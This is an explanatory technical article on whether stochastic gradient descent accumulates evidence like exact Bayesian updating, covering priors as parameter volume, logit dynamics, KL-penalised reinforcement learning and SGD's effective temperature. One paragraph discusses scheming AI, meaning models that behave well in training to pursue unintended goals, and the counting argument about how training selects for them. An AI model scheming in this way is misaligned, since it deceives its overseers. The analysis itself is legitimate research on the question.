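# Whether stochastic gradient descent accumulates evidence like exact Bayesian updating

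## Bayesian updating, stochastic gradient descent and why they are compared

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a neural network by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in many small steps, each meant to lower the network's error on a few randomly chosen examples. Bayesian updating is the rule of probability theory for revising the probabilities of competing hypotheses as evidence comes in. Researchers compare the two because both take in data bit by bit and tend to end up with hypotheses that predict the data well, although SGD moves a single point through a space of parameters while Bayesian updating reweights every hypothesis at once. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, call the relation between them a long-standing open question in the theory of deep learning.

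Much of the dispute concerns very small differences in how well networks predict the data. Suppose one kind of network predicts slightly better than another, but the worse kind is far more common among all possible networks. Given enough data, exact Bayesian updating will come to favour the better kind, however slight its advantage. It is much less clear that SGD will, because its steps are noisy and the advantage may be far smaller than the noise.

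### Loss, prior and posterior

A network that classifies images or predicts the next word assigns a probability to each possible answer. Its loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct answer, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0.69 nats if that probability was 0.5, 0.11 nats if it was 0.9, and zero if it was 1.

Probabilities of independent examples multiply, and logarithms turn products into sums. The total loss over a dataset is therefore the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to all the correct answers together, which statisticians call the likelihood. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, write the likelihood as e raised to the power of minus the total loss. The loss that SGD lowers is thus the negative logarithm of the likelihood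 that Bayes' rule uses, and the comparison between the two methods largely depends on this link.

Bayes' rule combines the likelihood with a prior, the probability of a hypothesis before any data, to give a posterior, its probability afterwards. For a hypothesis h with average loss L(h) over n examples,

P(h | data) ∝ P(h) · e^(−n·L(h)).

Now take two hypotheses. A has the lower average loss, by δ nats per example. B has the higher prior, by a factor of R. Dividing one posterior by the other removes the constant of proportionality, and taking logarithms leaves

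ln [P(A | data) / P(B | data)] = −ln R + nδ.

The left side is the log-odds of A against B. It starts at −ln R and rises by δ per example on average. It reaches zero, where the two are equally probable, at

n = ln(R) / δ.

Suppose B starts out a million times more probable than A, and A's advantage is a millionth of a nat per example. Where B gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5, A gives it 0.5000005. The natural logarithm of 10^6 is about 13.8, so A and B become equally probable after about 1.4 × 10^7 examples. After another 1.4 × 10^7, A is a million times more probable than B.

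The number of examples needed to overturn the prior is proportional to the logarithm of the prior ratio R, so raising R from a million to a trillion only doubles it. Cutting the loss difference δ tenfold multiplies it by ten. With enough examples, exact updating overturns any fixed prior as long as δ is not zero.

Even for a perfect Bayesian, chance affects when the log-odds reach zero, because the gap between A and B varies from one example to the next and δ is only its average. If A describes the source of the data exactly and B very nearly does, the gap on a single example has a standard deviation of about √(2δ). In the case above, chance shifts the log-odds by roughly 5 nats in either direction by the time they should reach zero, which can make them cross millions of examples earlier or later. Chance can't delay the crossing indefinitely, because the evidence grows in proportion to n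 and the scatter only in proportion to √n.

### One step of SGD

SGD works with the gradient of the loss: the list of slopes that tells, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. At each step the training program draws a batch of B examples at random, computes the gradient of the loss on each, averages these gradients, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

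θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · (average over the batch of ∇ℓᵢ(θ(t))).

Here θ stands for all the parameters, ℓᵢ for the loss on example i, and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size.

Averaging over the whole dataset would give the true slope, but every step would require a full pass through the data. A batch gives an estimate, and the random difference between the estimate and the true slope is the gradient noise. This noise arises because different examples can push the same parameter in different directions. A picture of a cat may push it up and a picture of a truck may push it down, so a batch that happens to contain too many cats will raise the parameter even if the full dataset would leave it unchanged.

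The noise averages to zero over many draws. In their review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) give its covariance as roughly C/B, where C is the covariance of the gradients across examples and B is the batch size. Along a direction in parameter space with per-example variance σ², the typical size of the noise is therefore σ/√B, so quadrupling the batch size halves it.

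At a minimum of the loss, the average gradient is zero, but the gradients for individual examples generally still differ unless the network fits every example perfectly. The noise therefore persists, and with a constant learning rate the parameters keep moving. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) describes constant-rate SGD as first moving towards an optimum and then bouncing around near it. This bouncing gives the first hint of a Bayesian interpretation, because the parameter values visited around the minimum form a distribution, and one can ask whether that distribution is the posterior.

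An obvious difficulty, though, is that each SGD step depends on the slope at the current parameters. If A and B lie far apart in parameter space, the gap δ between them does not enter the calculation, so there is no running total of nδ to compare with ln R. Any preference SGD builds up for A has to be reflected in where the parameters have moved.

Engineers also seldom use plain SGD. Lavie and colleagues describe AdamW as a very common default in large-scale training. AdamW rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients and also shrinks the parameters a little at each step. Most of the theory concerns plain SGD, so applying a result to large models takes an extra assumption.

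### What a prior means for a network

A posterior is a distribution, but a training run produces only one network, so the comparison has to be with the distribution of networks that many runs would produce. Two runs with the same data and settings usually end with different parameters because their random starting parameters and the order of their batches differ. Any one trained network is a single draw from the distribution of these outcomes. Even if that distribution matched the posterior exactly, a single network would not average over hypotheses as a full Bayesian prediction does. Researchers can estimate the distribution by brute force for small networks, but not for large language models. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained between ten thousand and a million copies of a network per experiment and counted how often each function appeared.

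The blog post *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* compares the distribution of SGD runs after t updates with the Bayesian posterior after the same t batches. The random starting point corresponds to the prior, and the loss corresponds to the negative log-likelihood.

Before training, a program draws every parameter of the network from some simple distribution, typically a bell curve around zero. Each draw yields a network that computes some function, and very many draws yield the same function. Mingard and colleagues define the prior probability of a function as the probability that a randomly drawn network computes it. If 3% of random networks sort a set of test images in one particular way, that way of sorting them has a prior of 0.03. The prior is therefore the share of parameter space that a function takes up, weighted by the initialisation distribution. It depends on the network's architecture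 and the choice of initialisation, not on anyone's opinion, and it can differ enormously between functions.

These volumes can also be tiny. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, studied Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters. They estimated that a random draw of the parameters has about a one in 10^(3.6 × 10^8) chance of landing in the region around the trained model where predictions differ from its own by less than 0.01 nats on average. In the units of the log-odds formula, that is about 830 million nats. Training data can still provide enough evidence to outweigh such a small prior probability, because they run to billions of words and an untrained model predicts nearly all of them badly. In any case, the choice between two trained solutions depends on the ratio of their volumes, which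 may be modest even when both volumes are very small.

The same idea extends from single functions to whole regions. Smith and Le compare solutions by their evidence, which is the likelihood averaged over the prior. Near a minimum, the evidence splits into a term for the loss at that minimum and an "Occam factor", roughly the fraction of the prior parameter space that is consistent with the data. If two minima have equal loss, the broader one has more evidence.

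### Three claims under one name

People who say that SGD is approximately Bayesian may mean different things. *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (2025), a broad survey, cites results about constant learning rates and concludes that training with SGD may amount to approximate Bayesian inference "whether we realize it or not". That conclusion covers at least three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

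A little notation keeps them apart. Suppose that over many training runs the odds of ending at A, with its slightly lower loss, against B, with its R-fold greater volume, are

odds(A : B) = e^(kδ) / R.

The number k measures how much weight training gives to the loss difference, in units of examples. In exact Bayesian updating, k = n because each of the n examples counts once and its influence does not fade.

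**SGD picks among equally good solutions by volume.** Here δ = 0, so k drops out and the odds are 1/R. Mingard and colleagues found a close correlation of this kind in small networks. Their basic definition of the posterior assigns a likelihood of one to a function that fits every training label and zero to any other, so only the prior distinguishes between the functions that fit. Agreement with this posterior is therefore evidence about volume but does not determine k. Even the role of volume is disputed. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reports that gradient training generalises better than random sampling of networks that fit the data, though this advantage generally shrinks as the training set grows. Scherlis and Belrose think that training real networks probably does not sample from the Bayesian posterior, but they find it reasonable that volume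 decides between basins, which are regions from which training leads to the same low-loss area.

**SGD weighs loss differences as Bayes' rule does.** Here δ is not zero, and the claim is that it enters exponentially, as in the formula, with some definite k. Mandt and colleagues derive such a result near a single minimum, and show how to choose the learning rate and batch size so that the points SGD visits approximately follow a given posterior. If k differs from n, the result is a tempered posterior, in which the data count for more or less than they should. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) states with little qualification that SGD with small steps and small batches has a tempered posterior as its equilibrium. Hennick and De Baerdemacker conclude more cautiously that the match is local and depends on which regions SGD can reach.

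**SGD keeps adding up evidence for as long as training lasts.** This means that k grows with the number of examples, which does not follow from the second claim. Suppose the learning rate and batch size hold k at ten thousand (the later discussion of effective temperature explains how). Then an advantage of 10^-6 nats multiplies the odds by e^0.01, or about 1.01. With R at a million, B remains the likelier outcome by about 990,000 to one, however long training continues. An exact Bayesian would switch to A after about fourteen million examples.

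Opinion divides most sharply over this last claim. According to the blog post *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025), gradient noise sets a floor under the loss, and the optimiser can't detect differences below it. On that view, k stops growing once training reaches the floor. One reply is that noise partly cancels over many steps while a steady slope does not, so an advantage too faint to show in any one batch may still add up. Both views can be right, depending on the shape of the loss. The advantage may add up if a faint slope leads all the way from B to A, but not if the two are valleys separated by a ridge.

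The answer matters for an argument about whether AI systems will scheme, which means behaving well in training as a means to goals that the training did not intend. The counting argument, which Carlsmith examines at length in *Scheming AIs* (2023), is that training will probably produce a schemer because many more goals lead to scheming than to the intended behaviour. But a schemer has to do extra reasoning about when to behave well, and this may slightly reduce its performance. The comparison is therefore between a small δ and a large R. In a toy case of Carlsmith's, there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal that performs well. If all goals carried equal weight, exact updating with a δ of 10^-6 nats would overturn that ratio after about 7 × 10^7 examples, while a process whose k stayed at ten thousand would barely change it.

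## Simple cases where the two can be compared exactly

A few models are small enough to solve both Bayes' rule and gradient descent by hand. SGD reproduces the Bayesian answer exactly in some of them, but in others it takes tens of thousands of times longer to reach that answer, or never does. Most of the difference comes from two choices unrelated to the data, which are how the step size changes over time and which quantity the gradient acts on (the parametrisation).

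### Estimating an average

Suppose the data are numbers drawn from a bell curve with a variance of one and an unknown mean. The model has a single parameter θ, its estimate of that mean. The loss on an example y is ½(y − θ)² nats plus a constant, so the gradient is θ − y, and SGD with a batch of one takes the step

θ(t) = θ(t−1) + η(t) · (y(t) − θ(t−1)).

If the learning rate falls as 1/t, the first step replaces the starting value with the first example, the second moves halfway to the second example, and θ is always the plain average of the examples so far. This average is also the mean of the Bayesian posterior under a flat prior. If the prior is instead a bell curve centered on θ(0) that carries as much information as t₀ examples, θ equals the posterior mean after every step when SGD starts at θ(0) with a learning rate of 1/(t + t₀). All the examples so far have equal weight in both cases.

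With a constant learning rate η, the weight of each old example shrinks by a factor of 1 − η at every step. At η = 0.01, it falls to 37% of its initial value after 100 steps and to 0.004% after 1,000, so the estimate depends mostly on roughly the last 1/η examples. The starting value, which plays the role of the prior, fades at the same rate. Its weight is also 0.004% after 1,000 steps, whereas exact updating with a prior worth 100 examples would still give the prior a weight of 9%.

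This matters for small loss differences because the variance of the SGD estimate levels off at about η/2, while the variance of the exact posterior keeps falling as 1/n. If the true mean is 0 and another hypothesis puts it at 0.01, that hypothesis has an average loss 0.00005 nats per example higher than the true one. At η = 0.01, the SGD estimate still has a standard deviation of 0.07 after a billion examples, seven times the gap between the two hypotheses. The standard deviation of the exact posterior reaches 0.01 after 10,000 examples and keeps shrinking. Averaging θ over the whole SGD run would recover most of the information missing from its latest value.

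### Natural gradient and the Kalman filter

Ollivier (2017), in *Online Natural Gradient as a Kalman Filter*, proved a version of this result for models with any number of parameters. A Kalman filter estimates the hidden state of a system, such as the position of a vehicle, from noisy measurements. It approximates the posterior with a bell curve and updates the curve's mean and covariance after each measurement. The natural gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to changes in the parameters. Using the natural gradient makes learning insensitive to the units of each parameter.

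Ollivier showed that a natural-gradient method that processes one example at a time with a learning rate of 1/(t + 1) is the same algorithm, step for step, as an extended Kalman filter (the version for nonlinear models) applied to a hidden state that never changes. The theorem requires the running estimate of the Fisher matrix to use the same rate as the parameters. The initial Fisher matrix then corresponds to the inverse of the prior's covariance.

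Other learning rates correspond to filters with fading memory. At a constant rate η, the filter multiplies the log-likelihood of all earlier observations by 1 − η with each new observation, as in the example of the average. At a rate that falls as 1/√t, the filter uses about the √t most recent observations, or roughly the last thousand after a million. Ollivier also shows how to stop the prior from fading by adding a pull towards the prior mean (a form of weight decay) and a matching term in the Fisher matrix. The old data still fade, so the result is a tempered posterior that combines the full-strength prior with only the recent evidence.

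The match with Bayes' rule is exact for linear models with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior. For a neural network, the filter is a first-order approximation around a single point, and a single Gaussian can't represent two solutions separated by a region of higher loss. The full method is also impractical for large networks because the number of entries in the Fisher matrix is the square of the number of parameters, about 10^15 for a model with 31 million. Ollivier notes that the 1/t schedule is often too slow in practice, especially when training starts far from good parameters.

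A gradient method can also update the parameters of a distribution instead of those of a single network. Jones, Chang and Murphy (2024), in *Bayesian Online Natural Gradient (BONG)*, start from the prior and take one natural-gradient step on the expected log-likelihood of the new data. If the model is conjugate, meaning that the prior and posterior have the same mathematical form, this single step gives the exact Bayesian posterior.

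### Two hypotheses and one trainable weight

Estimating an average involves a single peak. For a choice between two separate hypotheses, the smallest model is a mixture that predicts each example with probability

p = w · p_A + (1 − w) · p_B,

where w = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Hypotheses A and B are fixed, and only z, the log-odds of A against B, changes in training. Machine-learning researchers call such a number a logit. The weight w belongs to a single network, so R here means how much more weight B has than A inside that network at the start, and not how often separate training runs would end at B.

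Bayes' rule adds the log-likelihood ratio ln(p_A/p_B) to z for each example. The SGD step follows from differentiating −ln p with respect to z:

z ← z + η · w(1 − w) · (p_A − p_B)/p.

When A and B make similar predictions, the last factor is close to ln(p_A/p_B), so SGD adds roughly η·w(1 − w) times the evidence that Bayes' rule adds. That multiplier is at most η/4, and it starts at about a millionth of η if A starts with a millionth of the weight.

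*Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (2026) describes the gradient of the loss on one example as the displacement from the current weights to the Bayesian posterior weights. Suppose A has a weight of 10^-6 and predicts the next example better by a thousandth of a nat. Bayes' rule raises the weight by a thousandth of its value, which is 10^-9. SGD adds that 10^-9 to z, which is −13.8, so z barely changes.

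If A's advantage is δ on every example, integrating these steps shows that SGD takes about R/(ηδ) examples to bring A level with B, while Bayes' rule takes ln(R)/δ. For example, with R = 10^6, δ = 10^-3 and η = 1, Bayes' rule takes about 13,800 examples and SGD takes about a billion. The first half-billion only raise A's weight from one millionth to two millionths. Raising R to a trillion would double the Bayesian figure and multiply the SGD figure by a million. The SGD estimate is rough because the real advantage varies between examples. If A describes the source of the data exactly, that variation roughly doubles the average step toward A while w is small, so SGD still takes about half a billion examples when R = 10^6.

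A larger learning rate would not fix this well. Setting η to a million would give the right speed at w = 10^-6, but at w = ½ each piece of evidence would count 250,000 times over. AdamW might do better, since its rescaling of steps would largely cancel the factor w(1 − w) if z were a parameter of its own. But in a real network the balance between two ways of behaving probably depends on many shared parameters, and it isn't clear that the factor would still cancel.

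Work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, shows that gradient noise does not cause this slowness. The standard "softmax policy gradient" method also trains logits, one for each possible action. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, point out that it scales each logit's step by the action's probability, so an action that has become rare recovers very slowly. They tested this in a game of matching pennies in which the opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner sees the exact payoff of every action in every round. A rule called Hedge, which leaves out the probability factor, had nearly constant regret (the shortfall compared with the best fixed choice) however long the game was. The softmax method's regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, and in proportion to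 the number of rounds once they added a useless third action.

An even starker example has three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) starts the learner with 94% of the probability on the worst action. With 5% on the best action and 1% on the second-best, the learner comes close to the optimum within 100 steps. With 1% on the best and 5% on the second-best, it first moves towards the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 steps to move away from it.

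Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, return to this example with a modified rule that gives more weight to actions that are both surprising and better than average. They prove a bound on the escape time that grows only with the logarithm of the initial probability ratio R, apart from a factor of one over the total probability outside the dominant action. With two actions, that factor is about R, and working through their equations shows that the modified rule escapes no faster than the ordinary one.

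Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analyse a mixture of any number of fixed policies, or ways of responding to prompts, in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They train only the logits, by exact gradient ascent on the average reward. Every policy that earns less than the best eventually loses all its weight, however small its shortfall. If two policies are equally good and better than some third, the ratio of the initially heavier policy's weight to the other's keeps growing, whereas Bayes' rule would leave it unchanged. In this parametrisation, a head start therefore counts for more than it does under Bayes' rule, whether the policies' rewards differ slightly or not at all.

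Barzdukas and colleagues also built such a mixture into a language model, Gemma 3 1B. They fine-tuned it to answer multiple-choice questions either as "Alice", who answers correctly on prompts labelled A and refuses those labelled B, or as "Bob", who does the reverse. After reinforcement learning on A prompts alone, the model almost always answered as Alice. On the same questions, accuracy rose from 40% to 63% with the A label and fell from 40% to zero with the B label. This is good evidence that training can select between policies a model already contains. But the two policies started at nearly even odds and differed greatly in reward, so the experiment doesn't test how long a small advantage takes to overcome a large R.

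### Updates that bring back the logarithm

The problem with the logit comes from adding a change that is already proportional to w. Exponentiated gradient avoids this by multiplying each hypothesis's weight by e raised to η times the gradient of the log-likelihood, then rescaling the weights to sum to one. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) derives the rule as a form of gradient ascent that uses relative entropy, rather than straight-line distance, to measure how far the new weights are from the old ones. Under this rule, the log-odds of A rise by η(p_A − p_B)/p per example, with no factor of w(1 − w), and overturning R takes about ln(R)/(ηδ) examples.

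If the exponent contains the log-likelihood instead of its gradient, and η is one, the rule is exactly Bayes' rule. *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time* (2026) treats one such "exponential weights" step as both an optimisation step and a Bayesian update. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) shows that Bayesian updating has the form of the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection without mutation.

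Orseau, Lattimore and Legg (2019), in *Soft-Bayes*, compare several of these rules on mixtures trained by log-loss. After each example, their own rule moves the weights a fraction η, the learning rate, of the way to the Bayesian posterior. Over any sequence of data, its total loss exceeds that of a single hypothesis by at most (1/η)·ln(1/w) nats, where w is the hypothesis's initial weight. A smaller η slows the accumulation of evidence, but the bound still grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. For a weight of one in a million, the bound is 13.8 nats at η = 1, where the rule is Bayes' rule, and about 1,380 nats at η = 0.01.

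Exponentiated gradient agrees with Bayes' rule only while the hypotheses make similar predictions. Suppose hypothesis A has a weight of 10^-6 and assigns the next observation a probability of 1, while hypothesis B assigns it 0.001. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of A by 1,000. Exponentiated gradient with η = 1 multiplies them by about e^998, so A receives essentially all the weight after one example. Orseau and colleagues prove that this instability can make the method perform very badly when different hypotheses are right at different times.

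One can also apply plain gradient steps directly to w. For a steady advantage, w rises by about ηδ/2 per example whatever its current value, so R has almost no effect and A reaches equal weight after about 1/(ηδ) examples. This is faster than Bayes' rule allows, because the gradient update largely ignores the prior. Orseau and colleagues warn that the update can also put all the weight on one hypothesis, after which a single observation that this hypothesis had ruled out causes an infinite loss.

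The figures below are illustrations for a steady advantage, with R = 10^6, δ = 10^-3 and η = 1.

| Update | Examples needed to overturn R | In the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | ln(R)/δ | 13,800 |
| Gradient step on the logit z | R/(ηδ) | 1,000,000,000 |
| Exponentiated gradient on the weights | ln(R)/(ηδ) | 13,800 |
| Gradient step on the weight w | 1/(ηδ) | 1,000 |

The hypotheses, data and loss are the same in every row, so whether gradient descent adds up evidence at the Bayesian rate depends on more than gradient descent itself.

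Neural networks don't train by exponentiated gradient, but stacking layers can produce something similar. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. Under simplifying assumptions about the inputs and the starting weights, such a network learns each pattern in the data independently. If a pattern has strength s in the data, the network represents it with strength u = a·b, where a comes from the first layer and b from the second. The gradient for a is proportional to b and the gradient for b is proportional to a. When the two are equal, u therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself:

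τ · du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The solution is an S-shaped curve. The time to go from u₀ to a later value u₁ is (τ/2s) · ln[u₁(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u₁))], which depends only logarithmically on the starting strength. For s = 1, reaching half strength takes 6.9τ from a start of 10^-6 and 13.8τ from a start of 10^-12. In simulations, Saxe and colleagues found that the formula fitted linear networks with small random starting weights reasonably well. It also fitted a nonlinear network on the same task, though they expected this to depend on the problem.

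The resemblance to Bayes' rule is only partial. The strength u stops growing when it reaches s, while Bayesian log-odds rise without limit. Learning a pattern of strength s lowers a squared-error loss by s²/2, so the learning time is proportional to 1/√δ, where δ is the loss difference, whereas Bayesian updating takes time proportional to 1/δ. The logarithm also disappears with three layers of weights, where the time grows as the cube root of 1/u₀, or about 100τ for a start of 10^-6. Adding more layers brings the exponent closer to one.

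### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for change

Developers often fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The quantity they maximise is

average reward − β · KL(π, π₀),

where π is the current policy and π₀ the starting one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over π's own outputs of ln(π/π₀). Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible policy gives each output x a probability proportional to

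π₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β),

where r(x) is its reward. They read this as a posterior, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. The objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence between π and this target, and that divergence is zero only when the two are the same.

Suppose the starting model produces one kind of output R times as often as another, and the common kind earns c less reward. At the optimum, the log-odds of the rare kind are −ln R + c/β. Here 1/β plays the role that the number of examples plays in Bayes' rule, but it doesn't grow, so more episodes bring the policy closer to the optimum without moving the optimum. With β = 0.05 and R = 10^6, the rare kind becomes more likely than the common kind only if c exceeds 0.69, which is more than two-thirds of the range if rewards run from zero to one. With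 c = 0.01, the rare kind's odds at the optimum are only 1.22 times its starting odds.

A weaker penalty lowers the threshold. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) mentions a β of 0.001, at which a difference in reward of 0.014 would be enough. It also notes that when two outputs earn equal reward, the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is the same as in the starting policy for any β. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that, as β shrinks, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the starting model. With no penalty, as Korbak and colleagues note, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* also attributes collapse onto a few outcomes to the objective itself, not just to a lack of exploration.

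The ceiling of c/β arises in much the same way as the fading influence of earlier data under a constant learning rate. In the equations of *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the penalty pulls the log-odds between good and bad outputs back towards their starting value at a speed of β times the distance they have moved. If rewards push the log-odds the other way at a steady speed c, the two effects cancel when the log-odds have moved by c/β.

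However, Korbak and colleagues' posterior is a distribution over the outputs of one model, not over possible networks, so a prior ratio here reflects how often the starting model behaves in a given way. Training also may not reach the optimum, because the network may be unable to represent it. Korbak and colleagues treat choosing the target and approximating it as separate problems. They also acknowledge that their account doesn't yet explain some regularities in real training runs, such as the roughly linear relation between reward and the square root of the divergence from the starting model.

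The ceiling also depends on keeping the same reference policy throughout. If developers trained to the optimum, made the resulting model the new reference, and repeated the process, each round would multiply the odds by e^(c/β) again. This kind of multiplicative update accumulates evidence without limit. In the illustration with c = 0.01, β = 0.05 and R = 10^6, the rare kind of output would become the more common one after 70 rounds.

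## The stationary distribution of SGD and its effective temperature

Plain SGD has a fixed effective temperature that plays the same role as 1/β in reinforcement learning with a penalty. This temperature comes from the gradient noise, and the theory behind it comes from the physics of particles in a fluid.

### Langevin dynamics

Langevin dynamics describes a particle that slides downhill through a thick fluid while the fluid's molecules knock it about. If the height of the landscape is the loss L, the particle's position θ changes in a short time dt by

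dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(2T) dW.

The first term pushes downhill. In the second, dW is a random kick with mean zero and variance dt in every direction, and the temperature T sets the strength of the kicks.

Now imagine a great many such particles in one dimension, with density p(θ). The slope L′ carries them downhill at a rate p·L′. The kicks spread them from crowded places to emptier ones, at a rate of T times the slope of the density, p′. The two flows cancel at every point when T·p′ = −p·L′, and the solution of that equation is

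p(θ) ∝ e^(−L(θ)/T).

The particles eventually settle into this distribution, called the stationary distribution, wherever they start. A point whose loss is higher by T is less probable by a factor of e (about 2.7).

With a flat prior, the posterior has the same form, e^(−n·L), so Langevin dynamics with T = 1/n samples from exactly the posterior. Any other temperature gives a tempered posterior. For the two solutions A and B, the odds in equilibrium are

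odds(A : B) = e^(δ/T) / R,

so the number k, the weight that training gives to a loss difference, is 1/T. This is the effective sample size.

R has a slightly different meaning here. A process in equilibrium no longer depends on its starting point, so the initialisation distribution no longer acts as the prior. Weight decay can act as the prior instead. If the loss includes a penalty of ½γ times the squared length of θ, the stationary distribution gains a Gaussian factor centred on zero, with a variance of T/γ for each parameter. Without a penalty, the prior is flat.

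In Ege Erdil's forum post *My impression of singular learning theory*, the probability that a neural network reaches a function is the number of parameter settings that compute it, multiplied by e^(−βL), where β is a constant that depends on the learning rate. Erdil calls this a "tempered Bayes paradigm".

### Sampling with added noise

Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, turned Langevin dynamics into a practical way to sample from a posterior by adding artificial noise to SGD. In terms of the average loss, each step is

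θ ← θ − η · (batch gradient) + ξ,

where ξ is random noise with a variance of 2η/n in every direction. This is the strength that T = 1/n requires. The method gives the data their Bayesian weight because the programmer has put the size of the dataset into the formula.

The minibatch gradient is also noisy, with a variance of η²σ²/B per step. Halving the learning rate halves the variance of the added noise but quarters that of the gradient noise. Welling and Teh therefore let the learning rate fall towards zero, slowly enough that the rates sum to infinity, so the parameters can travel any distance. The method behaves like ordinary SGD early on, while gradient noise dominates, and becomes a posterior sampler once the added noise is larger.

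Welling and Teh tested their gradient-based sampling method on a model with two parameters and 100 data points, whose posterior has two peaks. After 10,000 passes through the data, one example at a time, the samples matched the posterior very accurately. So a gradient method can weight two solutions in the proportions Bayes' rule gives, though it took a million steps in this test. They estimate that at the largest learning rate suitable for sampling, crossing the posterior takes on the order of one full pass through the data, or n/B steps for n data points and batches of size B.

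### The temperature of ordinary SGD

Ordinary SGD has only its gradient noise. Suppose this noise has the same variance in every direction and at every point. One step then moves the parameters by −η∇L plus noise with a variance of η²σ²/B. Langevin dynamics that runs for a time η moves them by −η∇L plus noise with a variance of 2Tη. The two agree if

T = ησ²/(2B), or 1/T = 2B/(ησ²).

The number of examples seen does not appear in either formula. With η = 0.01, B = 50 and σ² = 1, the effective sample size is 10,000, whether the run has processed a million examples or a trillion. Longer training brings the distribution closer to equilibrium but doesn't change the equilibrium odds. To give loss differences more weight, an engineer has to lower the learning rate or enlarge the batch.

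The earlier example of estimating an average fits this formula. At η = 0.01 and B = 1, the effective sample size is 200. An exact posterior has a variance of 1/200 after 200 examples, and the variance of the SGD estimate levels off at the same value.

If the learning rate η falls as 1/t, the inverse temperature 1/T grows in proportion to t, and in that example SGD accumulates evidence as fast as Bayes' rule. But a falling learning rate also slows all movement, so in a more complicated landscape the parameters may stop moving between solutions long before the temperature is low enough to favour the better one.

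Welling and Teh's condition for accurate sampling also involves nT, which equals the ratio of gradient noise to added noise, ηnσ²/(2B). Their method needs this ratio to be far below one, whereas ordinary SGD, which has no added noise, matches the posterior when nT is exactly one.

### Near a single minimum

Real gradient noise is stronger in some directions than in others. Mandt and colleagues worked out the stationary distribution for this case from four assumptions. The gradient noise follows a bell curve with covariance C/B, which is plausible for large batches because averages of many independent terms tend towards that shape. C is the same throughout the region that SGD visits. The steps are small enough for a continuous process to approximate them. And the loss is quadratic around its minimum:

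L(θ) = ½ θᵀAθ,

where A is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's curvatures, and every curvature is positive.

Under these assumptions, the stationary distribution is a bell curve centred on the minimum, and its covariance Σ satisfies

AΣ + ΣA = (η/B) · C.

In one dimension, with curvature a, this gives Σ = ησ²/(2Ba), which is T/a. A steeper valley holds the parameter more tightly. If the noise is equal in all directions, Σ is T times the inverse of A, in agreement with e^(−L/T). Otherwise each direction has its own temperature. (This simple statement requires that A and C share the same axes.)

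The difference matters even in the textbook case where the model describes the source of the data exactly and n is large. C then equals A at the minimum, as Mandt and colleagues note, and Σ is η/(2B) in every direction, so SGD's iterates spread equally far along steep and flat directions. The posterior has covariance A⁻¹/n, so its variance is ten times as large along a direction with a tenth of the curvature. The temperature of a direction is therefore proportional to its curvature, and the effective sample size is largest along the flattest directions.

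An engineer can still look for the learning rate that brings the two distributions closest together. Mandt and colleagues measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the stationary distribution from the posterior. Apart from constants, it is half of

ηn·Tr(C)/(2B) − D·ln(η/B),

where D is the number of parameters and Tr(C), the trace of C, is the sum of the per-example gradient variances over all of them. The first term grows with the learning rate because SGD strays further into regions of high loss. The second falls because a larger rate makes the distribution broader, and too narrow a distribution is also a poor match. The sum is smallest at

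η* = 2 · (B/n) · D/Tr(C).

At this learning rate, the temperature averaged over all directions is 1/n. Doubling the dataset halves the best learning rate, so no constant rate can match the posterior at every stage as data arrive.

For an exact match, the noise itself has to change shape. Mandt and colleagues replace the learning rate with a matrix H, called a preconditioner, that multiplies the batch gradient. The covariance equation becomes

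AΣ + H⁻¹ΣAH = (1/B) · CH.

If H = (2B/n)·C⁻¹, the right side is 2/n times the identity matrix, and the posterior covariance, Σ = A⁻¹/n, solves the equation. This preconditioner takes shorter steps in directions where the gradients are noisier. It needs a full D-by-D matrix, so it is impractical for large networks. If each parameter instead has its own learning rate, the best rate for parameter i is 2B/(n·Cᵢᵢ), where Cᵢᵢ is the variance of that parameter's gradient.

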